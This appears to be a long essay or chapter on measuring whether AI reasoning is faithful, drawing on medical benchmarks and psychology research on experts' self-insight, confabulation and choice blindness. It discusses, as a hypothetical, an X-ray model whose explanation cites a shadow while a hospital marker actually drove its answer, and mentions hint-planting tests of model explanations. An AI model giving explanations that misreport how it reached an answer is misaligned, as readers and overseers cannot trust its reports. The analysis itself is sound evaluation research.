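If step recall tracks something valuable, physicians should tend to prefer texts with high recall even when they can't see the reference steps. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, provide some evidence on this. They trained a small medical model on questions derived from clinical guidelines, and on the *MedCaseReasoning* test set its step recall was 62.8%, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.0. Two physicians then compared explanations from the two models without knowing which was which. They made 40 comparisons covering 30 cases, with these results:

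| Which explanation was better? | MedGuideX | GPT-5.0 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| More valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Truer to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| More concise | 17 | 16 | 7 |

On a favourable reading, recall and human judgment agreed. The physicians found the high-recall model's explanations more complete, even though they had seen the case, the correct diagnosis and the two explanations but not the reference steps. They also tended to prefer its reasoning on validity, which writing more would not by itself improve. The near tie on conciseness suggests they didn't find its explanations badly padded.

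But the researchers chose the 30 cases in a way that favoured MedGuideX. They took cases that both models had diagnosed correctly and selected ones where MedGuideX's explanation looked better on the same four qualities that the physicians would rate. They also required its recall to be at least as high as GPT-5.0's and its explanation to be at least 500 characters long. This excluded every case in which GPT-5.0 had the higher recall, so the comparison cannot show whether the physicians' preferences follow recall in those cases. Shen and colleagues disclose the selection and say that the preferences describe these cases only. I expect a random sample would show a smaller gap, although it could well still favour MedGuideX.

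GPT-5.0 also got more of the *MedCaseReasoning* diagnoses right in one try, 55.0% against 41.4% for MedGuideX. Choosing between the two by step recall would therefore favor the less accurate model.

### Rating "faithfulness" from the text alone

Some benchmarks have a judge rate the reasoning directly, without comparing it to expert steps, and may call one of the ratings "faithfulness". Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini rate reasoning from nine models on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, each from 1 to 5. They then averaged the ratings over the 10% of texts in which each model was most confident. They used this filter because many systems generate several answers and keep the most confident one.

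The rubric defines faithfulness as internal consistency, without hidden shortcuts or leaps. The judge sees the question, the model's full response and the correct answer, but nothing about how the model computed its response. Across the models and test sets, the ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost exactly the same order as using all four ratings. All three ratings were apparently measuring the same quality, roughly how orderly the argument is. Ten human annotators came within a point of the judge's rating 78% of the time, but they had the same texts and definitions, so they couldn't have detected a hidden cause of the model's response either.

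One of their examples shows how far this can be from faithfulness in the sense used here. A model had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first found a factor of 4, which gives 15. It then doubted this, tried another method and got 12, noticed the conflict, rechecked and correctly answered 23. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, partly because the text contradicts itself. If the model really did go wrong and recover, the text is an accurate report, and one that went straight to 12 would have scored higher despite being less faithful.

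A rating like this can still measure part of validity and catch some unfaithful text. If the stated steps lead to 15 and the final answer is 23, with nothing in between, something other than those steps presumably produced the answer. But a coherent text can pass even if it misreports how the model reached its answer. The imagined X-ray model that used the hospital marker but cited the shadow would score well, because its argument is consistent.

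Shen and colleagues use "faithfulness" in yet another way. Their "evidence faithfulness", the third row of the table above, measures whether an explanation sticks to the facts of the case, which is much closer to factual accuracy. Comparing faithfulness scores from different benchmarks therefore requires checking how each one defines the term.

### Turning expert reasoning into rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, that a grader applies to a model's output. Experts can use one to specify what a good answer must contain without prescribing every step towards it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the main examples. In HealthBench, a set of healthcare conversations, physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a weight, with negative weights for harmful content.

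Weighting criteria by importance avoids counting every step equally. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those the clinicians considered critical for safety. An unweighted average would have hidden much of this gap. The study used only five scenarios, however, so the exact percentages could easily change with a different set.

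Other rubrics address length and alternative lines of reasoning. *CLExEval* (2026) scores coverage of the key findings together with the absence of distracting or irrelevant material, so padding can lower the score. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has graders decide whether each inference is clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. The reasoning doesn't have to match a reference, so the argument from the urine test would get full credit. However, the grader needs enough expertise to recognize a good argument that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

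Shen and colleagues gave models a guideline and a patient, and a judge model credited the written reasoning only if it identified the decisive facts, applied the right rule and reached the correct action. Other valid routes also counted. MedGuideX chose the correct action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but two judge models credited its reasoning in only 58.9% and 60.1%. A medical expert who checked 50 of the second judge's verdicts agreed with 47. This design depends less on one expert's route, but experts do not fully control the scoring, because a language model also labelled the correct actions.

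These rubrics are better references for validity than a single case report, but they are much less useful for judging faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues review only "expressed" reasoning, meaning what a response shows, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. They call faithfulness the weakest area and found only one clinical study that altered the reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it.

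The gap matters whenever a rubric requires the model to state something. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion to a passage in a source document, so readers can check where it came from. Ten models answered almost all the questions about guidelines correctly, but earned fewer than half the points when they had to work from complete laboratory reports. They usually spotted the abnormal results but seldom stated the evidence that applied. The researchers deduct points for leaving it out because a clinician needs the evidence to check a recommendation, which is a good reason to require it. However, a model could have used a guideline without naming it, or named one that made no difference to its recommendation.

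## Experts' stated reasons compared with statistical models of their decisions

Reviewers can't tell from a single rationale how much each reason influenced the expert's decision. But if an expert judges a hundred cases in which the symptoms vary, researchers can estimate how much each symptom affects her judgments and compare the result with the reasons she gives. This comparison is a fairly direct test of whether experts know what influences their decisions.

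### How policy capturing works

Researchers call the method policy capturing, or judgment analysis. A "policy" here is the way a person turns information into verdicts, and a cue is one piece of that information, such as a patient's age. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers choose some cues and build many imaginary cases by varying them. They often keep the cues uncorrelated. If every old patient in the set also had diabetes, nobody could tell which of the two a doctor was responding to.
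2. The expert judges every case, for instance by giving the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that she would prescribe a drug.
3. The researchers fit a regression to that one expert's judgments. It is an equation that predicts her judgment $\hat{y}$ from the cues $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

They choose the numbers $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that bring the predictions closest to her actual judgments. With the cues on a common scale, these numbers are her fitted weights.

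4. The expert says how much each cue mattered to her, often by dividing 100 points among them. These are her stated weights.
5. The researchers compare the two sets. The closer the match, the better her self-insight.

*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) traces the 100-point method to Hoffman. A regression of this kind shows which cues a person's judgments vary with, and by how much, but as Hoffman pointed out in 1960, it doesn't describe a thought process. The weights also depend on the cases. If cholesterol hardly varies from patient to patient, its fitted weight will be low even for a doctor who cares about it a great deal.

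Imaginary patients seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least in some specialties. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe a study in which rheumatologists judged the severity of their patients' arthritis, then judged the same findings on paper some weeks later. In a typical result, the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.9.

The comparison in the last step is easy to misread. Suppose a doctor's weights come out like this (the numbers are invented):

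| Cue | Stated weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 30 | 60 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 30 |
| Blood pressure | 20 | 5 |
| Family history | 15 | 3 |
| Age | 10 | 2 |

A high correlation can suggest excellent self-insight despite large errors. The two columns correlate at 0.90, but the doctor understates the weight of her main cue by half and gives the last three cues 45 points between them when they should get 10. The correlation is high because both columns fall from top to bottom, and it doesn't measure how steeply each one falls.

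Her stated weights still show that she knows quite a lot about her own policy. If the cues are uncorrelated, predictions made from her stated weights would correlate at 0.85 with predictions made from her fitted weights, compared with 0.66 for predictions that weight all five cues equally. But someone who relied on her stated weights would badly misjudge how much blood pressure affects her decisions.

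### What British family doctors said and did

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, made this comparison with 35 general practitioners (GPs) in and around Plymouth. Each GP saw 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues, and clicked on a line to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards they rated each cue from 0 (no bearing on their decisions) to 10 (maximum bearing). The researchers had usable judgments from 33 GPs and ratings from 34.

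On average, the GPs said that about ten of the 13 cues had influenced them. The regressions found a statistically significant influence for about four. Some of the medically relevant cues show where the difference came from:

| Cue | GPs who said it influenced them (of 34) | GPs with a significant fitted weight (of 33) | Median rating | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
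| Diabetes | 31 | 22 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 | 6 | 0.06 |

The counts of significant weights probably make the GPs look worse than they were. On average, the regression explained 42% of the variation in a GP's judgments. At that level of fit, with 130 cases, a cue needs a fitted weight of roughly 0.14 to reach significance, so a GP who gave family history a small but real weight would usually appear to have ignored it. The last two columns don't have this problem. Family history got a median rating of 7, not far below cholesterol's 9, but its average fitted weight was about a sixth of cholesterol's.

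Evans and colleagues plotted every GP's rating of every cue against its fitted weight, and the points formed a triangle. When a GP said that a cue hadn't mattered, it generally hadn't, but cues that a GP said had mattered a lot only sometimes had. On this task, the GPs' reports were therefore more reliable for identifying the cues they hadn't used than the ones they had.

Harries, who was on the team, used the same data in her thesis and added two tasks, on preventing migraine and on hormone replacement therapy. Many of the same GPs took part. On each task, an average of about four of the 13 cues had a significant weight, and no GP used more than eight. GPs who spent longer on each case didn't use more cues. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.66, 0.69 and 0.67 on the three tasks. Despite these respectable correlations, GPs often over-rated cues, as in the invented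 example.

Inconsistency can't fully explain why the GPs gave high ratings to more cues than had a significant effect on their decisions. They may have had no stable policy to report on the cholesterol task. When most of them judged the first 30 patients again about ten months later, their new answers correlated with the old ones at only 0.35 on average. But on the migraine task, where the same correlation was 0.71 and the regressions explained 64% of the variation, the GPs still gave high ratings to too many cues.

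It is less clear whether experts also understate their most important cue, as the doctor in the invented example does. Earlier reviewers thought people typically did, but Harries concluded that her GPs did not. However, her method of putting the two sets of weights on a common scale makes understatement hard to see. She scaled the stated weights as if they accounted for all the variation in a GP's judgments, whereas the fitted weights accounted for only part of it, so the stated weights tend to look larger. Decisions about migraine drugs were still a clear exception. The dominant cue was how often a patient had migraines, and its average fitted weight was higher than its average stated weight. The 100-point method, by contrast, tends to lower the stated weight of the most important cue, because excess points given to minor cues leave fewer for it.

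### How much the results vary

Harries also compiled a table of earlier studies, which had very mixed results. In a study by Reilly and Doherty, students said how much various features of a job mattered to them and then judged 115 jobs. The weights they stated correlated at 0.20 with the weights fitted to their judgments. The correlation was 0.44 when students stated their weights after judging the jobs, so they had apparently learned about themselves from the task. Luckett and Hirst found average correlations between 0.76 and 0.86 in four groups and regarded this as generally good self-insight.

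People in these studies commonly claimed to use more cues than they did. In 1970, Summers and colleagues had 131 students judge countries on four cues. Only 26% of the students used all four, but 98% said they did. The students weren't experts on the subject, but the task was easy to report on because they had far less to keep track of than 13 facts about a patient.

The worst result for experts comes from a 1986 study by Kirwan and others, which tested how well each of 89 rheumatologists' stated weights predicted that doctor's own judgments of arthritis. For 49 of the doctors, the stated weights did worse than giving every cue the same weight. On average, stated weights explained 39% of the variation in judgments, equal weights 41% and fitted weights 73%. The cues were correlated, which helps equal weights predict well. When patients who are worse on one measure tend to be worse on the others,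 almost any sensible set of weights gives similar predictions. The correlation makes the doctors' poor showing against equal weights less serious, but it doesn't explain why fitted weights did so much better than both.

Kirwan and colleagues report that rheumatologists' detailed descriptions of their policies did no better than points, so difficulty with expressing the policies in points probably doesn't explain the mismatch. Policies that the rheumatologists described after making all their judgments explained 34% of the variation, while regressions fitted to earlier judgments explained 88% on new patients. For the GPs, the average rank correlation was 0.59 for the cholesterol drugs and 0.64 for migraine. It should have been nearly perfect if they knew the order of the cues and misjudged only the distances between them, an explanation Harries considered.

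### Agreement that exists only in the explanations

Doctors' stated policies also tend to agree more than their decisions do. Harries calculated the decisions each GP would have made by following their stated weights exactly, did the same with their fitted weights, and measured agreement between GPs on a scale from 0 to 1. For the cholesterol drugs, agreement was 0.62 with the stated weights and 0.46 with the fitted weights. For hormone therapy the figures were 0.63 and 0.53, and for migraine they were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.76.

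Kirwan and colleagues give the example of two doctors diagnosing ear infections from the look of the eardrum. The rule that best fitted the first doctor's diagnoses was simply that a red eardrum means infection. The second doctor's rule also included a pink eardrum or one with visible blood vessels. When asked for their policies, the first doctor added that an eardrum could count if it was dull, pink and painful, and the second mentioned bulging. Each description fitted the doctor's own diagnoses nearly as well as the statistical rule did. But if both doctors had followed their descriptions, they would have agreed on at least 80% of cases, whereas the rules fitted to their diagnoses gave the same diagnosis in only 58%.

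Discussion may not reveal such differences. Two clinicians choosing patients for an arthritis trial judged 90 imaginary patients, and their judgments correlated at 0.63. After they discussed their decisions in detail for an hour and judged 30 more, the correlation was 0.64. They then saw graphs of their fitted weights and discussed those for another hour, after which the correlation rose to 0.76. This is an anecdote about only two people, but it suggests that the fitted weights contained information that neither clinician had managed to tell the other.

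Similar rationales from several experts are therefore weaker evidence for a benchmark than they appear. The experts may have learned the same textbook account of how to decide, and each may depart from it differently.

### When the unmentioned cue is the patient's sex

The Plymouth GPs mostly erred by claiming too much, but a study of referrals for heart patients found the opposite error. In *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit and referral*, Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2013) asked 36 Canadian physicians to judge 32 imaginary candidates for cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised recovery programme after heart surgery. The cues were the patient's sex, age, type of procedure, motivation, and whether they had muscle or joint pain. Overall, the physicians judged that women would benefit less than men. Comparing stated with fitted weights suggested that one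 in three physicians were unaware of their own bias. The physicians generally had modest self-insight, and here too they agreed with each other more in their stated policies than in their fitted ones.

The figure of one in three is rough, because thirty-two cases aren't many for estimating one person's weights. It is still troubling for expert rationales, because a hospital would want an explanation to reveal exactly this kind of influence. The result may differ from Plymouth's because some reasons are more respectable than others. Being male is a recognized risk factor for heart disease, and 25 of the 34 Plymouth GPs said they were more likely to prescribe to men, although only five detectably were. A patient's sex is much harder to defend as a reason to expect less from rehabilitation. If experts tend to report the reasons they think they should have, they will overstate the respectable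 ones and omit the others.

### Looking at a cue and being moved by it

A GP who sincerely reports that family history mattered, when it barely did, may be remembering having looked at it. To test this, Harries had 30 GPs make decisions about patients whose details stayed hidden until the GP chose to reveal them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports that the pattern of what GPs chose to look at resembled their ratings of what had influenced them, but not the weights in the statistical models fitted to their decisions.

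In a companion study, 32 GPs tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. Harries found that they did better than chance at recognizing both the policy they had stated and the one researchers had fitted to their decisions, so GPs do know something about how they decide. But they were no better at recognizing the stated policy than the fitted one. If their ratings had captured private knowledge that the regressions missed, their stated policies should have been easier to recognize.

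If this account is right, many expert rationales accurately report what the expert paid attention to, but readers mistake them for reports of what influenced the decision. A radiologist who traces a region of an X-ray while talking, as radiologists did for *CheXthought*, leaves good evidence that she examined that region, but not evidence of whether it changed her diagnosis. Harries's results also fit a different explanation, that doctors look at and report certain cues because they have been taught that those cues are important. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made a similar suggestion in 1977 about people's explanations in general.

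### Evidence that people do know their own weights

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. People then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

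The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Morris and colleagues checked whether these figures were misleading. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Counting only the three attributes that mattered most to each person gave 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people weren't just good at naming what they had ignored. The average gap between stated and fitted weights was 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is some evidence that the correlations don't hide errors like those in the invented example, although an average over nine attributes can still hide a large error on one of them.

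People might do this well just by noticing that they kept choosing the larger home, without any special access to their own minds. The other two studies tested this by showing each person's choices to an observer, who tried to work out the weights and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers knew something that the observers didn't work out from the choices alone. But the observers still averaged about 0.63 for homes, so much of the accuracy there didn't require introspection.

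The average correlation in the study of homes would have surprised most specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation, the mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The decision scientists were much better at predicting how many people would correctly report their method of choosing, such as whether they had relied on one attribute or weighed several. The mean guess was 36%, and the actual figures were 35% and 36%. Random guessing would have given about 17%, so people had some knowledge of their method, but most got at least part of it wrong.

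Morris and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated self-insight because they assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of the people in the new studies chose that way. The others took shortcuts, such as relying on one attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. If researchers fit the wrong kind of model to someone's choices, they get the wrong weights, and that person's accurate report will look inaccurate.

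It is uncertain how far the results apply to experts. The participants were members of the public choosing things for themselves, such as which film to watch, where there is no correct answer. The attributes were laid out in a table, whereas a radiologist has to find the relevant features in an image. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it later. Doctors normally get no such instruction. Morris and colleagues also note that people may be unwilling to learn or admit that social biases affect their choices, which is the situation in the Canadian study.

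Expertise could make people's explanations of their decisions more accurate or less. A doctor has better vocabulary for describing a case and has thought about such cases many times. But Harries suggests that people who have been explicitly taught how a task should be done may report what they were taught instead of what they did. Someone choosing between two rental homes has had no such teaching to report.

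The figures also differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The Plymouth GPs' average correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 fall between those for films and those for homes. In both sets of figures, knowing which way a cue pushed the decision raises the correlation, and that is probably the easy part. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a correlation of this size counts as good self-insight. The invented example suggests that the answer depends on how one wants to use the report.

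### Did the wrong model make doctors look bad?

Harries had anticipated a version of the criticism of older methods in the doctors' case. A GP might follow a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as ignoring everything else if the patient doesn't want the drug. The regression would then give too little weight to cues that mattered a lot in some cases, and the GP's high ratings for those cues could be right.

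A doctor who follows such a rule should give the same answer when a case is repeated, even though the regression fits the answers badly. Harries found no GP with that pattern. The GPs whose judgments the regression fitted badly also tended to give different answers to repeated cases.

She then tested more complicated models on 36 GPs who had judged 100 patients, once for their risk of heart disease and once for whether to prescribe. In one model, well-controlled and poorly controlled diabetes could push the decision in different directions. In others, the effect of a cue could depend on the patient's cholesterol or attitude to treatment. At least one of these changes improved the fit for 21 of the 36 GPs on prescribing and 19 on risk. If the simple model had understated these GPs' self-insight, their scores should have been lower than those of the remaining GPs, but there was no significant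 difference. In the risk judgments, GPs who used diabetes in a more complicated way were actually less likely to over-rate it (nine of 13) than the others were (22 of 23).

This only partly answers the criticism. Harries recoded just two cues and otherwise tried combinations that GPs had mentioned, but doctors might follow many other rules. Her samples were also too small to reliably detect a moderate difference.

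But two of the three shortcuts that Morris and colleagues describe are special cases of a weighted sum. A doctor who relies only on cholesterol gives every other cue a weight of zero, and an ordinary regression should estimate those weights as close to zero. If that doctor claims to use ten cues, the claim is wrong by either method. The third shortcut, noting only which of two options is better, doesn't apply to doctors who judge one patient at a time. A better model would probably raise the GPs' scores somewhat, mostly by reducing noise, but the number of cues they appear to use is unlikely to rise from four to ten.

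Another objection is that the imaginary patients were too artificial. In real life, overweight patients often have high blood pressure, so a doctor can look at either one and reach much the same decision. A doctor who switches between them might reasonably call both important. If researchers make the two cues independent, each would get only a modest fitted weight, and the doctor would seem to have overrated both. Harries thought this might be part of the explanation for the pattern but not all of it, since studies with realistically correlated cues, including the one with 89 rheumatologists, had also found poor self-insight.

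### From weights to rationales

Stated weights summarize many decisions, but a rationale explains a single decision, which may depend on a cue that rarely matters. In a regression, each cue contributes its weight multiplied by how far the patient is from average on that cue. If a patient's only unusual feature is a terrible family history, it will tip the decision even for a doctor who gives family history a low weight, and a rationale that cites it would be accurate. Policy capturing therefore can't show that any single rationale is false. But if this doctor cites family history for patient after patient, it can show that she is probably not describing what drives her decisions. Researchers have since applied the same design to language models, which can judge far more cases than a doctor has time for.

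The reasons that GPs overstated were often good. Family history, high blood pressure and hardened arteries do raise the risk of heart disease, and Evans and colleagues suggest that the GPs knew this but found it too hard to weigh so many factors at once. A GP's stated policy may therefore be a better argument for prescribing than the policy the GP followed, which would make it a better reference for valid reasoning than for how doctors think. These studies can't establish whether the prescriptions were right, because the patients were imaginary and had no outcomes to check.

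Step recall gives a model credit for repeating even the reasons that experts overstate. Suppose the doctor in the invented example writes one step for each of her five cues. A model with the same fitted weights could accurately report that it relied on cholesterol and diabetes, which account for 90 of the 100 points, but it would score only 40%, while a model that listed all five cues would score 100% regardless of how it reached its answer.

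## Experiments and think-aloud records on how well people know their own reasons

Policy capturing infers what influences a person from the pattern of many decisions, so a critic can always blame a mismatch with the person's stated reasons on the statistical model. Experiments can avoid this problem. Researchers secretly change one feature of a situation, see whether people's choices shift, and then ask them why they chose what they did. If the choices shift and nobody mentions that feature, their explanations have left out something that mattered.

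### Changing a cause without telling anyone

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, interviewers who claimed to be running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

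In another experiment, people watched one of two interviews with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, yet most people who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their opinion of him as a person had apparently affected how they judged these traits, but they denied it. People who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less.

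Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that did not produce the choice. It is worse than an omission for anyone who relies on explanations, because readers who know an explanation is incomplete can look for what is missing, but a confabulated explanation seems complete.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Only some versions described the baby's messy crib. The scene had the same emotional impact either way, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The Plymouth GPs may have made a similar mistake when they gave high ratings to cues that barely affected their prescriptions.

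These results don't measure how often people misexplain themselves in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes the selection less of a problem, but the situations still weren't a random sample.

### Two wrong explanations can agree

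Nisbett and Wilson also proposed that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause that kind of choice, using theories they share with other members of their culture, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. For example, a stocking's knit and sheerness sound like reasons to prefer it, while its place on a table doesn't.

If this is right, someone who never faced the choice should be able to give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each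 detail had affected each judgment. A group of observers who hadn't seen the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgments.

The table shows how the readers' average reports correlated with the actual effects of the details and with the observers' average estimates.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
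| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence. The observers were too, with estimates that correlated with the actual effects at 0.98, since it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments, readers and observers agreed closely with each other, but both were wrong.

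Agreement is therefore a risky way to grade explanations. A scorer who compared the readers' explanations with the observers' would have found excellent agreement on all four judgments, although the explanations were accurate for only one. A language model that has learned from human writing has presumably picked up the same shared theories, so it could match an expert's rationale the way the observers matched the readers, even if neither text reports what produced the answer.

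Each correlation compares averages for just five details, so any one of them could be far off. Averages also hide individual differences. If one reader liked clumsy people and knew it, the group's average wouldn't show that. In the studies of homes and films, Morris and colleagues compared individual choosers with individual observers and found that the choosers knew more about their own weights. So shared theories can't fully explain people's knowledge of their own reasons, at least for choices like those.

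Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers in policy-capturing studies were partly right about how much weight they gave each factor, and suggested that these experts were remembering what their training had taught them to weigh. If so, a stockbroker's account of how another stockbroker decides might predict her own decisions just as well as her account of herself. Nisbett and Wilson recommended that researchers collect both accounts and compare them.

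### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment reveals an influence only in the group as a whole. Some people who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals whose stated reasons couldn't be right.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 occasions, or 13%. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the total was still no more than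 26%. People were no more likely to notice the swap when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Those features can't have produced the original choice. But other people, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, praised something that only the original face had, such as a smile, so at least some of them had kept a trace of their real reasons.

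The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for swapped faces with the reasons they gave for faces they had chosen. The two sets of reasons were about the same length, and raters who didn't know which was which found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports.

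Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the comparison by computer in case human raters had missed something subtle. They collected new reports from 80 people and analysed 228 about real choices and 163 about swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed differences. They still found very few differences between the two kinds of report.

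Because the texts are similar, a reader can't separate accurate reasons from inaccurate ones by how detailed or confident they sound. The similarity doesn't establish that people also make up their reasons for real choices, which the 2005 paper raises as a radical reading of its results. People might answer by looking at the photograph and describing what is attractive about it. If it shows the face they chose, they will often mention the features that attracted them in the first place. This method would give a false report only after a swap.

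That is a problem for anyone who reviews expert rationales, and perhaps more so for datasets such as MedThink-Bench, where the physicians may have seen the answers before writing their reasons. If people can fluently justify choosing a face they had rejected, a physician can probably write a normal-looking rationale for a diagnosis she wouldn't have reached on her own. She would surely object to an absurd diagnosis, though, because a diagnosis can be wrong in a way that a preference between faces can't.

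The effect extends beyond trivial preferences. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews an experiment in which passers-by talked to two strangers and then tried to pick each of them out of a line-up of six photographs. The experimenters swapped one of the choices for a different person, and over 40% of the witnesses didn't notice. In another experiment, people filled in a survey about moral and political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the statements participants had rated. Participants missed the reversal on more than half of the trials, and some defended the opposite of their original opinion.

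Cochran and colleagues also describe a longer-lasting effect. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if the experimenter had handed them the face they had chosen, but only 57% if he had swapped it. They had come to prefer the face they thought they had chosen. So a reason that played no part in someone's first decision may influence the next one.

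### What the experiments leave open

A person who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues suspected that people assume the experimenter knows what he is doing. They ran the face task on a computer with 77 students, who had a button to report that they had chosen the other card. Partway through, some of the students saw a fake error message, and an actor came to fix it, acting either competently or incompetently. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen him act incompetently reported the mistake, compared with 11% of those who had seen him act competently and 13% of those who had seen no error.

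The groups were small, and by the last swap the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the result suggests that some of the apparent blindness in earlier experiments was trust in the experimenter. Marchant and colleagues also cite a study by Petitmengin and others in which detection was 33% normally and 80% after an interviewer had guided people through a careful description of how they chose. People may have more access to their choices than their answers to a quick "why?" show. Even so, more than half of the students who had just watched the actor fumble didn't report the next swap.

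A different objection to the stocking experiment is that people can miss an influence on a decision without being wrong about their reasons. Perhaps people examined the stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed slightly better because they saw it last. Someone who then says "I chose this pair because it seemed the best" is telling the truth. Her answer leaves out why it seemed the best, but the interviewer didn't ask that. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reappraisal of the experiment, argues along these lines that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection.

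Experimenters can also describe the cause wrongly. Nisbett and Wilson say they don't know exactly why position mattered. One possibility they mention is the habit of shopping around before settling on anything. If the order of inspection mattered, rather than position on the table itself, a shopper who denied that position had affected her was denying something only roughly true. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that other causes may have mattered more than the one under study.

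Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, applied this kind of criticism to a much wider range of research. They argued that to test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask people soon after a decision about the information they really used, and that psychologists had exaggerated unconscious influences partly because their tests didn't do this. In one of many replies published with the review, Ogilvie and Carruthers agreed that researchers need better tests but thought that scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, had already restated the stronger view that a large part of the mind is inaccessible however hard people introspect.

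The objection about the stockings matters less for judging AI than for the philosophy of introspection. Suppose the hospital marker on an X-ray makes a model treat a faint shadow as a serious one. The model's explanation could cite the shadow, which would be part of what produced the answer. The hospital would still need to know about the marker, because the same shadow will get a different answer at another hospital. An explanation can be accurate about the last step of a decision and still omit the cause its reader most needs to know. Researchers have since used the same design on language models, by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

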